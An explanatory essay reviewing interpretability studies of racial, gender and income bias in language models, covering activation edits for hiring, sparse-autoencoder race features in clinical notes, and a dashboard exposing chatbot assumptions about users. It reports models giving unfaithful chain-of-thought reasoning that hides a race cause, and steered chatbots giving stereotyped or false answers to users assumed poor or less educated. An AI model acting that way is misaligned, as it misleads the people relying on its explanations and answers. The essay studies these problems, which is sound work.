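The college test was the best evidence that the edit removes more than a reaction to names. Karvonen and Marks took the names off the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, indicated Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory indicated White ones. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. The researchers had built the edit without college data, yet it reduced the gap to about 1 point in Mistral. In Gemma-3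 12B it reversed the gap, to 2.2 points in favour of Georgetown and Emory.

Colleges differ in prestige and other ways, so the original gap may not have been caused by race. The success of the edit makes race a more likely cause, because the direction came from texts that differed in the race they signalled. A comparison with an unrelated direction would strengthen the inference, especially because this model's acceptance rate changes so much after an edit. Still, an employer who only hid the names would have missed this gap.

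### An edit that failed on a bulleted list

Two months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had reported much less robust results. They studied two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, using invented university and job applications that were a few lines long and signalled race through the applicant's name. Gemma favoured White and Asian applicants, while LLaMA favoured Asian and Latino ones.

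To measure bias, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the model's decisions on four versions of each application, one for each race, and multiplied it by 100. The score is 50 if the model accepts two versions and rejects two, and 0 if it treats all four alike. They then averaged the scores over many applications.

Instructions often made bias worse. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score on job applications from 8.6 to 20.3. Other instructions brought the score to zero because Gemma rejected every applicant.

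Nguyen and Tan then searched for a race subspace, a set of directions that together represent race. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains the subspace on pairs of applications. It takes the part of the activation inside the subspace from a source application $s$ and the rest from a target application $t$:

$$H(t)' = P^{\perp} H(t) + P\,H(s)$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part inside the subspace, and $P^{\perp}$ only the part outside it. If the first number of an activation represented race, a target of (2.8, 7) and a source of (1.1, 3) would give (1.1, 7). Training searches for a subspace where this swap has the same effect on the decision as putting the source's name on the target's application. In Gemma, swaps in the best subspaces matched the effect of changing the name about 85% of the time.

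To reduce the bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. Gemma's bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 on university applications and from 8.6 to 5.3 on job applications. Removing the subspace altogether reduced bias further on university applications but made Gemma reject every job applicant. Removing a random subspace of the same size also made it reject every job applicant, so the rejections had nothing to do with race.

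Averaging the race subspace found with university applications also reduced bias on job applications. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same university applications as bulleted lists, the averaging cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the averaging lowered the bias score, but a control that averaged the entire activation lowered it almost as much, so little of the reduction was specific to the race subspace. Before any edit, Gemma had favoured applicants with White-sounding names but accepted only 19% of applicants whom the prompt described as White, which suggests that the direction of the bias can depend on how race appears in the text, even within one model.

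Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and took their directions from invented scenarios partly to see whether they could do better. They also used much larger models and changed one direction each for race and gender at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan changed 500 dimensions at a single layer and token. Any of these differences could explain the better result. The jump in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate looks like a mild form of the same problem, so an employer that edits a model should check acceptance rates on every format it uses.

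### Hidden differences in expertise

A model that passes a simple test may fail a realistic one, so it would be useful to find a warning sign in its activations. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) report one in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, a study of two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3-8B. They computed an expertise direction as the difference between the mean activations for expert sentences, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and for sentences typical of a beginner. A person's expertise score is how far the activation lies along this direction.

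Fuentes and Mueller's first experiment used questions from twenty occupations, each followed by a line about the person asking. Adults scored higher than children, as one would hope. They write that race, gender and income also affected the scores, though race and gender had little effect on the reading level of the answers. They conclude that outside tests underestimate bias.

Their figures support this conclusion only weakly. The caption under the main results reports no significant differences between gender and race groups. An appendix describes substantial gaps for combinations of race and gender, such as higher scores for Black and Hispanic women in Gemma-2-9B, and others within single occupations. But with so many comparisons, some gaps would appear by chance. The evidence for income is stronger, but income also affected the answers, which were more complex for high-income users in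 most occupations, so it isn't an example of hidden bias.

The second experiment used the 111 résumés from Karvonen and Marks, without the company descriptions. Fuentes and Mueller steered the models along the expertise direction and a second direction, which they computed from résumés that did or didn't suit the job. The table shows the percentage of candidates hired.

| Model and direction | Weakened | No steering | Strengthened |
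|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, expertise | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, suitability | 39.4% | 48.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, expertise | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, suitability | 71.4% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, expertise | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, suitability | 2.7% | 95.3% | 100.0% |

Both directions can clearly influence hiring, but it's less clear that expertise does so in normal use. In Llama-3-8B, the candidates the model rejected often had slightly higher expertise scores than those it hired, the opposite of what one would expect from the steering. The natural differences between candidates may be too small to matter.

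The scores would show a hidden bias only if they also differed by race or gender. According to the main text, they do differ, although hiring rates don't. The appendix reports no significant difference in either scores or hiring rates. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the four groups' average expertise scores range from 67.0 to 67.3. The widest racial gap in that model is on the suitability direction and favours Black candidates, 16.0 against 15.4.

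The equal hiring rates don't prove that the models are fair, either. With 111 résumés per group, each rate for Gemma-2-2B has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The experiment also left out the kind of context that had exposed the bias in other models.

Internal and outside evidence agree better in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), which tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Twenty of the models had been further trained to follow instructions and norms. Together, these 20 chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The other nine showed only small effects. In ten matched pairs of models, the further training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more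 than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. It also greatly increased the weight the models gave to qualifications, so the training partly just made them better at reading an application.

Wang and colleagues then measured how that training changed each characteristic's contribution to the decision inside Olmo-3-32B. By the last layer, the change was positive for women and Black candidates and negative for disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, it was positive for all three groups, but smallest for disabled candidates. The activations therefore match the ranking of the groups better than they match the penalty.

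### Whether to disclose a difference that changes nothing

Fuentes and Mueller want auditors to measure representations as well as outputs, because a new prompt or further training could cause a hidden bias to affect the outputs. Their results on race and gender don't show that this happens, but the concern is reasonable because the models that Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair until the prompt included a page about the company.

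A model that recognises names will probably represent some difference between them. In the invented example about income, Model A encoded gender perfectly but never used it. If every such difference counted as a bias, hardly any capable model could be called unbiased, and disclosing these differences would not help anyone tell fair models from unfair ones.

A developer could settle many cases by testing differences of a realistic size. It could patch the typical value for one group into the other group's files, with several companies' descriptions in the prompt, and count how many decisions change. If more change than chance would produce, the model is biased in the ordinary sense, and the employer should know. If nothing changes, the finding belongs in the developer's records, where an auditor can see it and ask for another test when the model or the prompts change. A rejected candidate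 has no use for the finding, since it played no part in her rejection.

### Explaining a rejection and correcting it

Affine editing can correct decisions without explaining any of them. To explain Todd Baker's rejection, an employer could rerun his résumé with a different name and pronoun and tell him: "Our software rejected your résumé under your own name and pronoun but recommended an interview when we changed them to those of a Black woman." Like the professor whom the directory had listed as a nurse, he could use this explanation to demand a new decision. The employer can run this test without access to the model's activations, but it has to choose to do so.

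The activations become more useful when the clue is a college or a turn of phrase that nobody thought to change. The employer could apply the edit to a single résumé and see whether the decision flips, but that test would be misleading for Gemma-3 12B. The edit made the model accept more candidates of both races, so many rejections would flip even if race had played no part in them. The employer would first have to measure how often the edit flips rejections of candidates from the favoured group.

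The correction also covers only the groups that researchers choose. Karvonen and Marks edited for Black and White candidates and for men and women. Their edit does not address the penalty for disabled candidates, and a midpoint may be the wrong target for them. Wang and colleagues point out that American disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation, not merely identical treatment.

It's an open question whether the law allows an employer to edit a hiring model based on a protected trait such as race. One argument for allowing it is that the edit applies the same formula to every candidate and doesn't require anyone's race as an input. But a developer has to sort texts by race to build the edit, and the employer can measure in advance which group will lose interviews. A Black candidate whom the unedited Mistral would have accepted could argue that the employer had changed her result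 because of race. A White candidate could complain if the employer had measured the original gap and not corrected it. In either dispute, a court would want each group's acceptance rates before and after the edit.

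## Clinical notes: a feature that stands for race

Doctors seldom mention a patient's race in a discharge summary, but a language model may still infer it from other details, as some hiring models apparently did from the name of a college. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for signs of this in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. They searched the features of ready-made sparse autoencoders for the one that best predicted race in real hospital notes, whereas Karvonen and Marks had computed a race direction from invented texts.

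### One feature among 16,000

The notes came from MIMIC-III, a research database of patient records from a Boston hospital. Ahsan and Wallace took one summary for each adult who had identified as Black or White. Every feature has a strength at every token of a note, and they kept only the highest. If a feature's strengths over five tokens are 0, 0, 7, 1 and 0, its value for the note is 7. A logistic regression then predicted the patient's race from the values:

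$$z_j = \max_t z_{t,j}, \qquad P(\text{Black}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

Here $z_{t,j}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at token $t$, and $w$ holds one weight for each of the roughly 16,000 features. Training penalises the total size of the weights, so most end up at zero and the probe relies on a small number of features. In both models, the most predictive feature was one for the term "African-American".

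This feature alone predicts race moderately well. For a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one White patient, the feature has a higher value on the Black patient's note 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one, compared with 50% by chance. These figures count ties as half.

The feature could still be a simple word detector, even though Ahsan and Wallace stress that only 4.3% of the notes mention race. If one patient in ten is Black and doctors mention race only for Black patients, then 43% of Black patients' notes mention it. A feature that detected only those mentions would score 0.43 + 0.57/2, or about 72%. If half the patients were Black, the same feature would score only 54%.

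The passages that activate the feature most strongly are better evidence. They mention "Black" and "African-American", as well as preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are relatively common among Black patients. But the feature also responds to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

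The models may treat cocaine or prison as a sign that a patient is Black. The autoencoder may also have combined several things that often occur together into one feature, in which case "African-American" is a poor name for it.

### Vehicle maintenance on a heart ward

Other labels were wrong for hospital notes. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, labelled one Gemma-2 feature "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". The label came from general text, where the feature responds to phrases about replacing parts. In the discharge summaries, the feature was active on aortic valve replacements, mitral valve replacements and tube changes. Another feature, labelled as highway development, responded to words such as "bypass", and one labelled as stock management responded to scheduling and discharge.

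Ahsan and Wallace therefore relabelled the features using the notes themselves. They gave a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, ten passages that strongly activated a feature and ten that didn't activate it, and had it write a description of the feature. They scored each description by how well it distinguished passages that activated the feature, including those that did so only weakly, from passages that didn't. One feature's label changed from "vehicle maintenance" to "medical procedures, interventions, or replacements, often involving valves or other devices".

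The new labels still need to be checked by hand. One new label referred to patients who were Russian or spoke Russian, but the researchers found that the feature responded to any ethnicity.

Wrong labels matter most when someone edits the model. In the biography experiment, reviewers disabled features that looked irrelevant to the task. A reviewer who trusted Neuronpedia's label might disable the "vehicle maintenance" feature in a medical model and damage its handling of heart surgery.

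### Predicting a belligerent patient

Because the race feature responded to signs of violence, Ahsan and Wallace tested whether it could make the models expect violence. They gave the models 500 accounts of hospital stays. For each one, the model had to state the patient's race, answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and then give its reasoning. They steered by raising the strength $z_r$ of the race feature:

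$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha\, z_{\max}$$

Here $z_{\max}$ is the strength of the most active feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the altered strengths. For the feature for Black patients, $\alpha$ was 0.03 in the smaller model and 0.06 in the larger one. If the most active feature had a strength of 100, the strength of the smaller model's race feature would rise by 3.

| Model | Feature strengthened | Outputs naming that race | Change in "Yes" answers |
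|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Black | 100% | +51 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | White | 80% | −1 point |
| Gemma-2-9B | Black | 78% | +80 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | White | 100% | +9 points |

In the middle layers, every feature for "white" also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell", so the researchers took the White features from later layers. This makes the comparison with White patients less direct, because steering in later layers leaves fewer layers in which the change can affect the answer.

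They also chose each $\alpha$ on a separate set of 100 notes, looking for a value that produced many "Yes" answers without much loss of fluency. The results therefore show how much the feature can change the answer, which may be much more than it does on ordinary notes.

A bigger difficulty is that the feature responds to prison and gunshot wounds as well as to race. Strengthening it could make a patient seem violent without any inference from race. In the larger model, "Yes" answers rose by 80 percentage points, but only 78% of the outputs called the patient Black, so at least a few answers must have changed in outputs without that label. Changing only the stated race in the notes would help separate the two effects.

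Ahsan and Wallace searched both models' steered reasoning for words such as "Black", "African" and "racial", and found none. In one example, the smaller model first wrote that the note did not mention race and answered "No". After steering, it called the patient African American and answered "Yes", citing stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

The researchers call this reasoning an unfaithful chain of thought, although the models wrote it after the answer and the researchers had themselves inserted the cause it omitted into the activations. It was still unfaithful because it left out that cause, and a nurse reading it would see an ordinary clinical argument.

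### States that no real note produces

Steering can also push a model into states it would never reach on its own. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common techniques, including replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction, all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

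Suppose, for example, that natural activations consist of two numbers and always lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from (0, 0). Now suppose a neuron becomes active only when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5. The sum never exceeds 1.41 for natural activations, so the neuron stays inactive in normal use. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so the neuron becomes active and can change the output.

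Grant and colleagues call such routes hidden pathways. An intervention that uses one may appear to confirm a hypothesis about the model's normal behaviour when it has activated a different mechanism. Divergence can also be harmless, for instance when it has no effect on later layers, so their finding doesn't invalidate steering in general.

The values of $\alpha$ in the belligerence test look small, but they are fractions of the strongest feature's activation, which might be far higher than the race feature's ever is. Checking that the output stays fluent could miss a hidden pathway, even though it would detect a broken model.

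*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a stricter check, used in an unrelated experiment. The researchers compared the altered activations with the natural variation at the same position in the text. They also made similarly large changes at the next token, and these affected the output in a markedly different way. A similar test could raise the race feature only to the strength it reaches in notes that mention race, and compare the result with that of an equally large change along an unrelated feature. Without such a test, nobody can tell how often the association with violence affects real patients.

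### A fix that worked on invented patients

Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce bias by setting the race feature to zero. They began with an easy task, asking the model to invent a one-line case description, including the patient's race, for a given condition. They generated 500 descriptions per condition and compared zeroing the feature with instructing the model to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | Black patients, original | With the instruction | With the feature ablated |
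|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

On average, the instruction lowered the share of Black patients by about 18 percentage points and the ablation lowered it by about 34. But the test favoured the ablation, because the researchers chose conditions that strongly activated the feature. The prompt also required the model to name a race, and ablating a feature for "African-American" may simply make that term less likely.

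The next tasks were closer to clinical work. In three of them, the model read an account of a patient's hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or uterine fibroids. Each account had two versions, which differed only in whether they called the patient African-American or White. The last task used Q-Pain, a set of cases in which the patient should always receive pain medication.

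They subtracted the model's score for "No" from its score for "Yes", then subtracted the White patient's result from the Black patient's. A gap of 0.51 multiplies the odds of "Yes" by $e^{0.51}$, or about 1.67, which would raise a probability from 50% to 62%.

| Task | Model | Gap before | Odds of "Yes", Black relative to White | Effect of ablation on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | +0.15 | 1.16 | None |
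| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | +0.18 | 1.20 | Smaller by 0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | +0.51 | 1.67 | Smaller by 0.05 |
| Pain medication | Gemma-2-2B | +0.17 | 1.19 | None |
| Pain medication | Gemma-2-9B | −0.20 | 0.82 | None |

All the gaps were statistically significant, but the smaller model's gap for pain medication favoured Black patients. This time the researchers ablated every feature they could find for race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. Doing so hardly helped, and ablating race features in five layers did no better.

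This is surprising because every case stated the patient's race in words that should activate these features. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks, race may be spread out and entangled with clinical concepts. Attention heads may also have moved the information to other tokens, in another form, before the middle layer. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for mortgage decisions, where autoencoders revealed no race features even though steering indicated that race affected the decisions.

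A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better than the ablation, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tasks. For cocaine abuse, it overcorrected, and the model leaned towards "Yes" for White patients. A hospital would still have to test the instruction on its own prompts, since similar instructions failed in the hiring experiments once the prompt described the company.

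A test that looks only at a model's answers can easily miss gaps of this size. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave the Q-Pain cases and six others to 24 configurations of 17 models. In 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex, they found no difference that survived correction for multiple testing. But an earlier stage of their work, on four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The gap of −0.20 in Gemma-2-9B would lower a probability of 50% by only 5 points.

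### Labels and proxies in three other models

A note can also indicate race indirectly, by mentioning a language or a country. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) compared such cues with explicit mentions of race in three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its clinical sentences came from MIMIC-III too. An example of an explicit mention is "Pt is 42 yo AA female", where AA stands for African American. The indirect cues include a patient's need for an interpreter.

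They trained separate probes on the two kinds of sentence, then searched the last four layers for neurons whose fixed output pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They interpreted these neurons by the words their outputs made more likely.

Neurons from the explicit sentences mostly promoted words such as "Asian", "African" and "black". Those from the indirect sentences promoted places and nationalities, such as Russia and Moscow for White patients and the Caribbean or Nigeria for Black patients. The link with Russia reflects the data, in which Russian was the most frequent language among White patients. One neuron in Qwen promoted "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation", and several others for Black patients promoted words related to slavery.

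Hu and colleagues then asked the models to infer race from the indirect cues alone, choosing between White, Black and Asian. For each model's most common error, they multiplied the activity of the neurons for the wrong label by 5 and made the result negative. The last column shows how many of the wrong answers became correct when they did this to neurons from the explicit sentences.

| Model | Most common error | Share of all errors | Corrected |
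|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | White patient labelled Asian | 27 of 36 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | White patient labelled Black | 16 of 21 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | White patient labelled Asian | 395 of 413 | About 80% |

The correction rates are less impressive than they seem. These neurons promote the words that the models had to choose between, and suppressing "Asian" leaves only two options, one of which is right. The models may have drawn the same inference from the note but been unable to output it. Intervening on neurons from the indirect sentences, which might have changed the inference itself, worked less well and left some of the original errors. Multiplying by 20 made Qwen answer "Unknown" 63% of the time.

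Hu and colleagues conclude that race cues are spread over many units and that the pattern differs between models. A hospital therefore can't apply one model's list of race features to another. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether these units influence diagnoses or treatment.

### When a medical model needs race

Even a reliable way to erase race from a model might harm patients. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied a formula for the risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults. A recorded family history of the disease raised the odds of developing it within ten years by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants.

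The likely reason is that Black participants more often didn't know their family history, so the absence of a recorded case was weaker evidence of low risk for them. A formula without race can't account for this, and it underestimated their risk. Adding race barely improved overall accuracy, but it raised the share of Black participants in the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could give more of them access to screening.

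Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, found a similar trade-off in 4,230 patients who had had surgery. Without race as an input, their model missed 12.0% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3.1% among White patients. With race, it missed 9.2% and 7.9%, respectively. But the model without race did slightly better for Black and White patients on a measure that weighs useful warnings against unnecessary ones.

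Removing race has probably helped elsewhere. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that new lung function equations, which average across groups, are thought to have improved early diagnosis of respiratory disease in Black people.

Removing race from a clinical model sometimes changes who gets a test without clearly changing the outcome. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to test a feverish child's urine through a catheter. The revised version dropped race and added two other predictors. It identified infections more equally in Black and other children, and recommended the procedure for 27 of 112 Black children for whom the old version had not. But neither the estimated benefit to patients nor the difference in benefit between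 the groups changed significantly.

These are all formulas with few inputs, so researchers can add or remove race and measure the result. In a language model, the feature for race may also carry clinical information. Ablating the Gemma-2 feature everywhere could affect how the model handles gestational hypertension in patients of any race.

*Bias in vital signs?* reports that machine-learning models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so deleting the word "Black" from the notes doesn't solve the problem either. Ahsan and Wallace don't try to stop their models from using race altogether, and object only to its use in tasks where it is irrelevant. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which tasks those are.

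### What a hospital could put on record

American hospitals may soon have to ask for this kind of evidence themselves. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), a rule taking effect on 28 December 2026 removes federal certification requirements on risk management for decision-support tools and on the information that accompanies them. Contracts and nondiscrimination laws still apply.

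KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a new rule under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The health department will no longer rely on disparate impact, meaning unequal results from a policy that looks neutral, to identify discrimination. Evidence that a model responds to race itself could therefore become more important in a complaint.

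A hospital could start its record with an outside test of the exact model, prompt and settings it uses. Young and Matthews recommend using several names for each group and measuring how often the model changes its answer when nothing in the case has changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds that a model can give the same answer but introduce stereotypes into its explanation, for example about a patient's lifestyle or perception of pain, so reviewers should read the explanations too.

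If the hospital used Gemma-2 and its own tests agreed with the published ones, it could add:

"One of the model's internal features responds to mentions of Black patients and also to cocaine use and imprisonment. Artificially strengthening it makes the model predict belligerence much more often. We do not know how much it affects predictions on ordinary notes. Disabling it did not reliably remove the differences we found in predictions for Black and White patients whose notes were otherwise identical."

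A doctor or auditor could understand this, and it gives the hospital a good reason not to use the model to predict belligerence. The hospital should also record which notes it used to label the feature. It could not claim to have removed racial bias, or present the model's written reasoning as evidence that race played no part.

A patient whom the model had flagged as likely to become belligerent would want to know why. If her note stated her race, the hospital could change the stated race and run the model again. Most notes don't state race, so the hospital could instead look for the passages that activated the race feature. Suppose the passage that activated it most strongly was a remark that her son was in prison. The hospital could delete the remark and rerun the model to see whether the flag disappeared. If it did, she could ask the hospital to withdraw the flag, whether the model had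 linked the remark to race or directly to violence.

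## A dashboard that shows users what a chatbot assumes about them

A chatbot's user can see the answers change as she rewrites her questions, but she may not know that the model makes assumptions about her. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an interface that displays these assumptions beside the conversation and lets the user change them. Two of the researchers, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, had proposed such a dashboard the year before but had not tested it on users.

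### Reading the chatbot's picture of its user

The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, and the dashboard covered four traits: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To train probes, the researchers needed conversations labelled with the user's traits. They found no suitable dataset of real conversations, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900, each with a user who had an assigned trait, such as being an adolescent or having little schooling.

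To read a trait, the researchers add an unfinished sentence to the conversation in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and take the activation at its last token. Each category has its own probe, a logistic regression that separates it from the others, so the probabilities needn't add up to 100%. The same user could score 80% for "female" and 40% for "male".

The table compares the probes with asking the chatbot about the user. The researchers tested both on invented conversations that they had kept out of training. The last column covers the steering test described below.

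| Trait | Probe correct | Chatbot correct when asked | Steering successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 48% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 10% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 60% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 41% | 97% |

The chatbot did poorly on gender because it declined to guess in 88% of the conversations. When the researchers made it complete the unfinished sentence instead, it was right 86% of the time. In one example, the middle layers predicted the correct gender and the last two layers overrode it. A model can therefore decline to guess even when its internal layers contain a prediction.

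Invented users are probably easier to classify than real ones, because the prompts asked for conversations that reflected the trait. The gender probe averaged 85% accuracy across men and women on comments by 3,044 Reddit users of known gender. The researchers dropped nonbinary users from the dashboard because the model's representation of them confused gender with sexuality.

### What changed in the answers

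The controls steer the model along a trait's direction at ten layers. For this steering, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's last message, where the model is preparing to answer the user rather than complete a sentence about her.

The researchers tested the controls on 30 questions per trait, chosen because the answers might depend on that trait. The chatbot answered each question twice, steered towards opposite ends of the trait, and GPT-4 had to match each answer to the kind of user it suited. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 matched the answers correctly in 93% to 100% of cases with the new directions, depending on the trait, and in 80% to 93% with the directions from the original probes.

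Some changes were ordinary personalisation. When steered to treat the user as wealthy, the chatbot recommended Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi, and greeted the user as "sir/madam". Other changes left the user worse informed. The chatbot had listed direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when steered to treat the user as having low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. When steered to treat the user as having little schooling, it compared DNA to a special book, which might help a child, but then wrongly said that a cell's new copy of itself is called a protein.

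### Nineteen people try the dashboard

Nineteen people took part in the user study. Seventeen were under 35, sixteen were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates. Each asked the chatbot for an outfit for a friend's party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan, using a plain chat window for one task, the dashboard for another, and the dashboard with its controls for the third. Every trait on the dashboard starts as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the dashboard shows the most likely category for each trait, with a percentage, and the user can set a category to 0% or 100% and get a new answer.

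After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot made assumptions about them or that those assumptions were so accurate.

Nearly half of the participants noticed biased answers, mostly by adjusting the controls. One man had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot planned only eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also got better answers as a "male" user and said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

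Ten participants trusted the chatbot more when the dashboard described them accurately, but discovering stereotyped answers often lowered trust. This pattern is reasonable because a chatbot that gives women vaguer advice deserves less trust from them.

Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy. On average, participants still wanted to see the information in future (6.1 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.0). Five said without being asked that the buttons were easier than typing their details into every prompt. However, Chen and colleagues didn't compare the buttons with a typed sentence such as "I'm a man", and relied on other researchers' findings that steering can do things prompting can't. Their participants were also unusually well educated, so other users might react differently.

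### Guesses based on soup and hobbies

Since the invented conversations contained many stereotypes, it is hard to tell whether the dashboard's probes detect a user's gender or her interest in, say, dresses. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separated the two in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a simulated user either states a trait or doesn't, then discusses food, drinks, hobbies and character traits for six rounds. The topics are either neutral, like bread, or stereotypical of some group, like miso soup for Asian users. They trained their probes only on the users' introductions, with an extra category for "no information", and tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

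When users discussed stereotypically Asian topics without stating their race, the probe for Gemma 2 classified 98.8% of them as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. These assumptions rarely appeared in the models' answers when users asked directly, "What is my race?" But when a user asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

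Stating a trait helped but didn't always prevent wrong inferences. When users stated their gender and then discussed topics associated with another gender, the probe for Llama assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect questions, such as requests for advice or stories, also mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

Steering could correct this when the researchers knew which trait the user had stated. At the end of the conversation, the models then rated the stated group most likely in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. When the user had stated nothing, the researchers steered towards "no information", as a "don't guess" button would. This steering generally failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

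### What the percentage leaves open

One man in the dashboard study kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard classified him as female. The dashboard was wrong about his gender but apparently showed what the chatbot assumed, and Chen and colleagues saw this several times. To explain the chatbot's answers, the dashboard only has to show the chatbot's assumptions accurately, even when those assumptions are wrong. The 78% figure instead compares the dashboard with the user. The dashboard could also be right about a user's age while the chatbot ignores it when choosing her exercises.

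The steering tests only partly close this gap. They show that a strong push along a trait's direction can change answers to questions chosen for their sensitivity to that trait, but not how much the trait influenced the answer a particular user received. The directions that steer best also differ from the ones that produce the percentages on the screen. The added sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", prompts the model to make a guess that it may not have made while answering.

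Probes can fail on unfamiliar conversations. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' neutral conversations, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", although the users had given no sign of their age. A dashboard built on those probes might tell an adult asking about bread that the chatbot assumed she was a child, and she couldn't tell whether the chatbot or the probe was wrong. Even an accurate reading may have little bearing on the chatbot's answers. Fuentes and Mueller found that their expertise scores varied more than the models' answers did.

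A better display would report how an assumed trait affected the answer, which the percentage doesn't show. The deployer could generate the answer again with the trait's value moved to a neutral point, repeat this a few times to allow for random variation, and tell the user only if something important changed: "This itinerary is two days shorter because the chatbot assumed that you have a low income." This would take more computing, and the neutral point would need its own tests because steering towards "no information" worked so badly.

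### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Participants in the dashboard study said they liked the display, but the study didn't test whether they understood the chatbot better afterwards. A later experiment, reported in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), came closer to testing this. Eighty people designed a chatbot for emotional support by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. About half then saw a circular diagram of the personality the prompt would produce, with traits such as how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic the chatbot would be. The others saw only definitions of the traits.

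The diagram came from difference-of-means directions in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The researchers checked the directions on prompts written to express each trait at five levels. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

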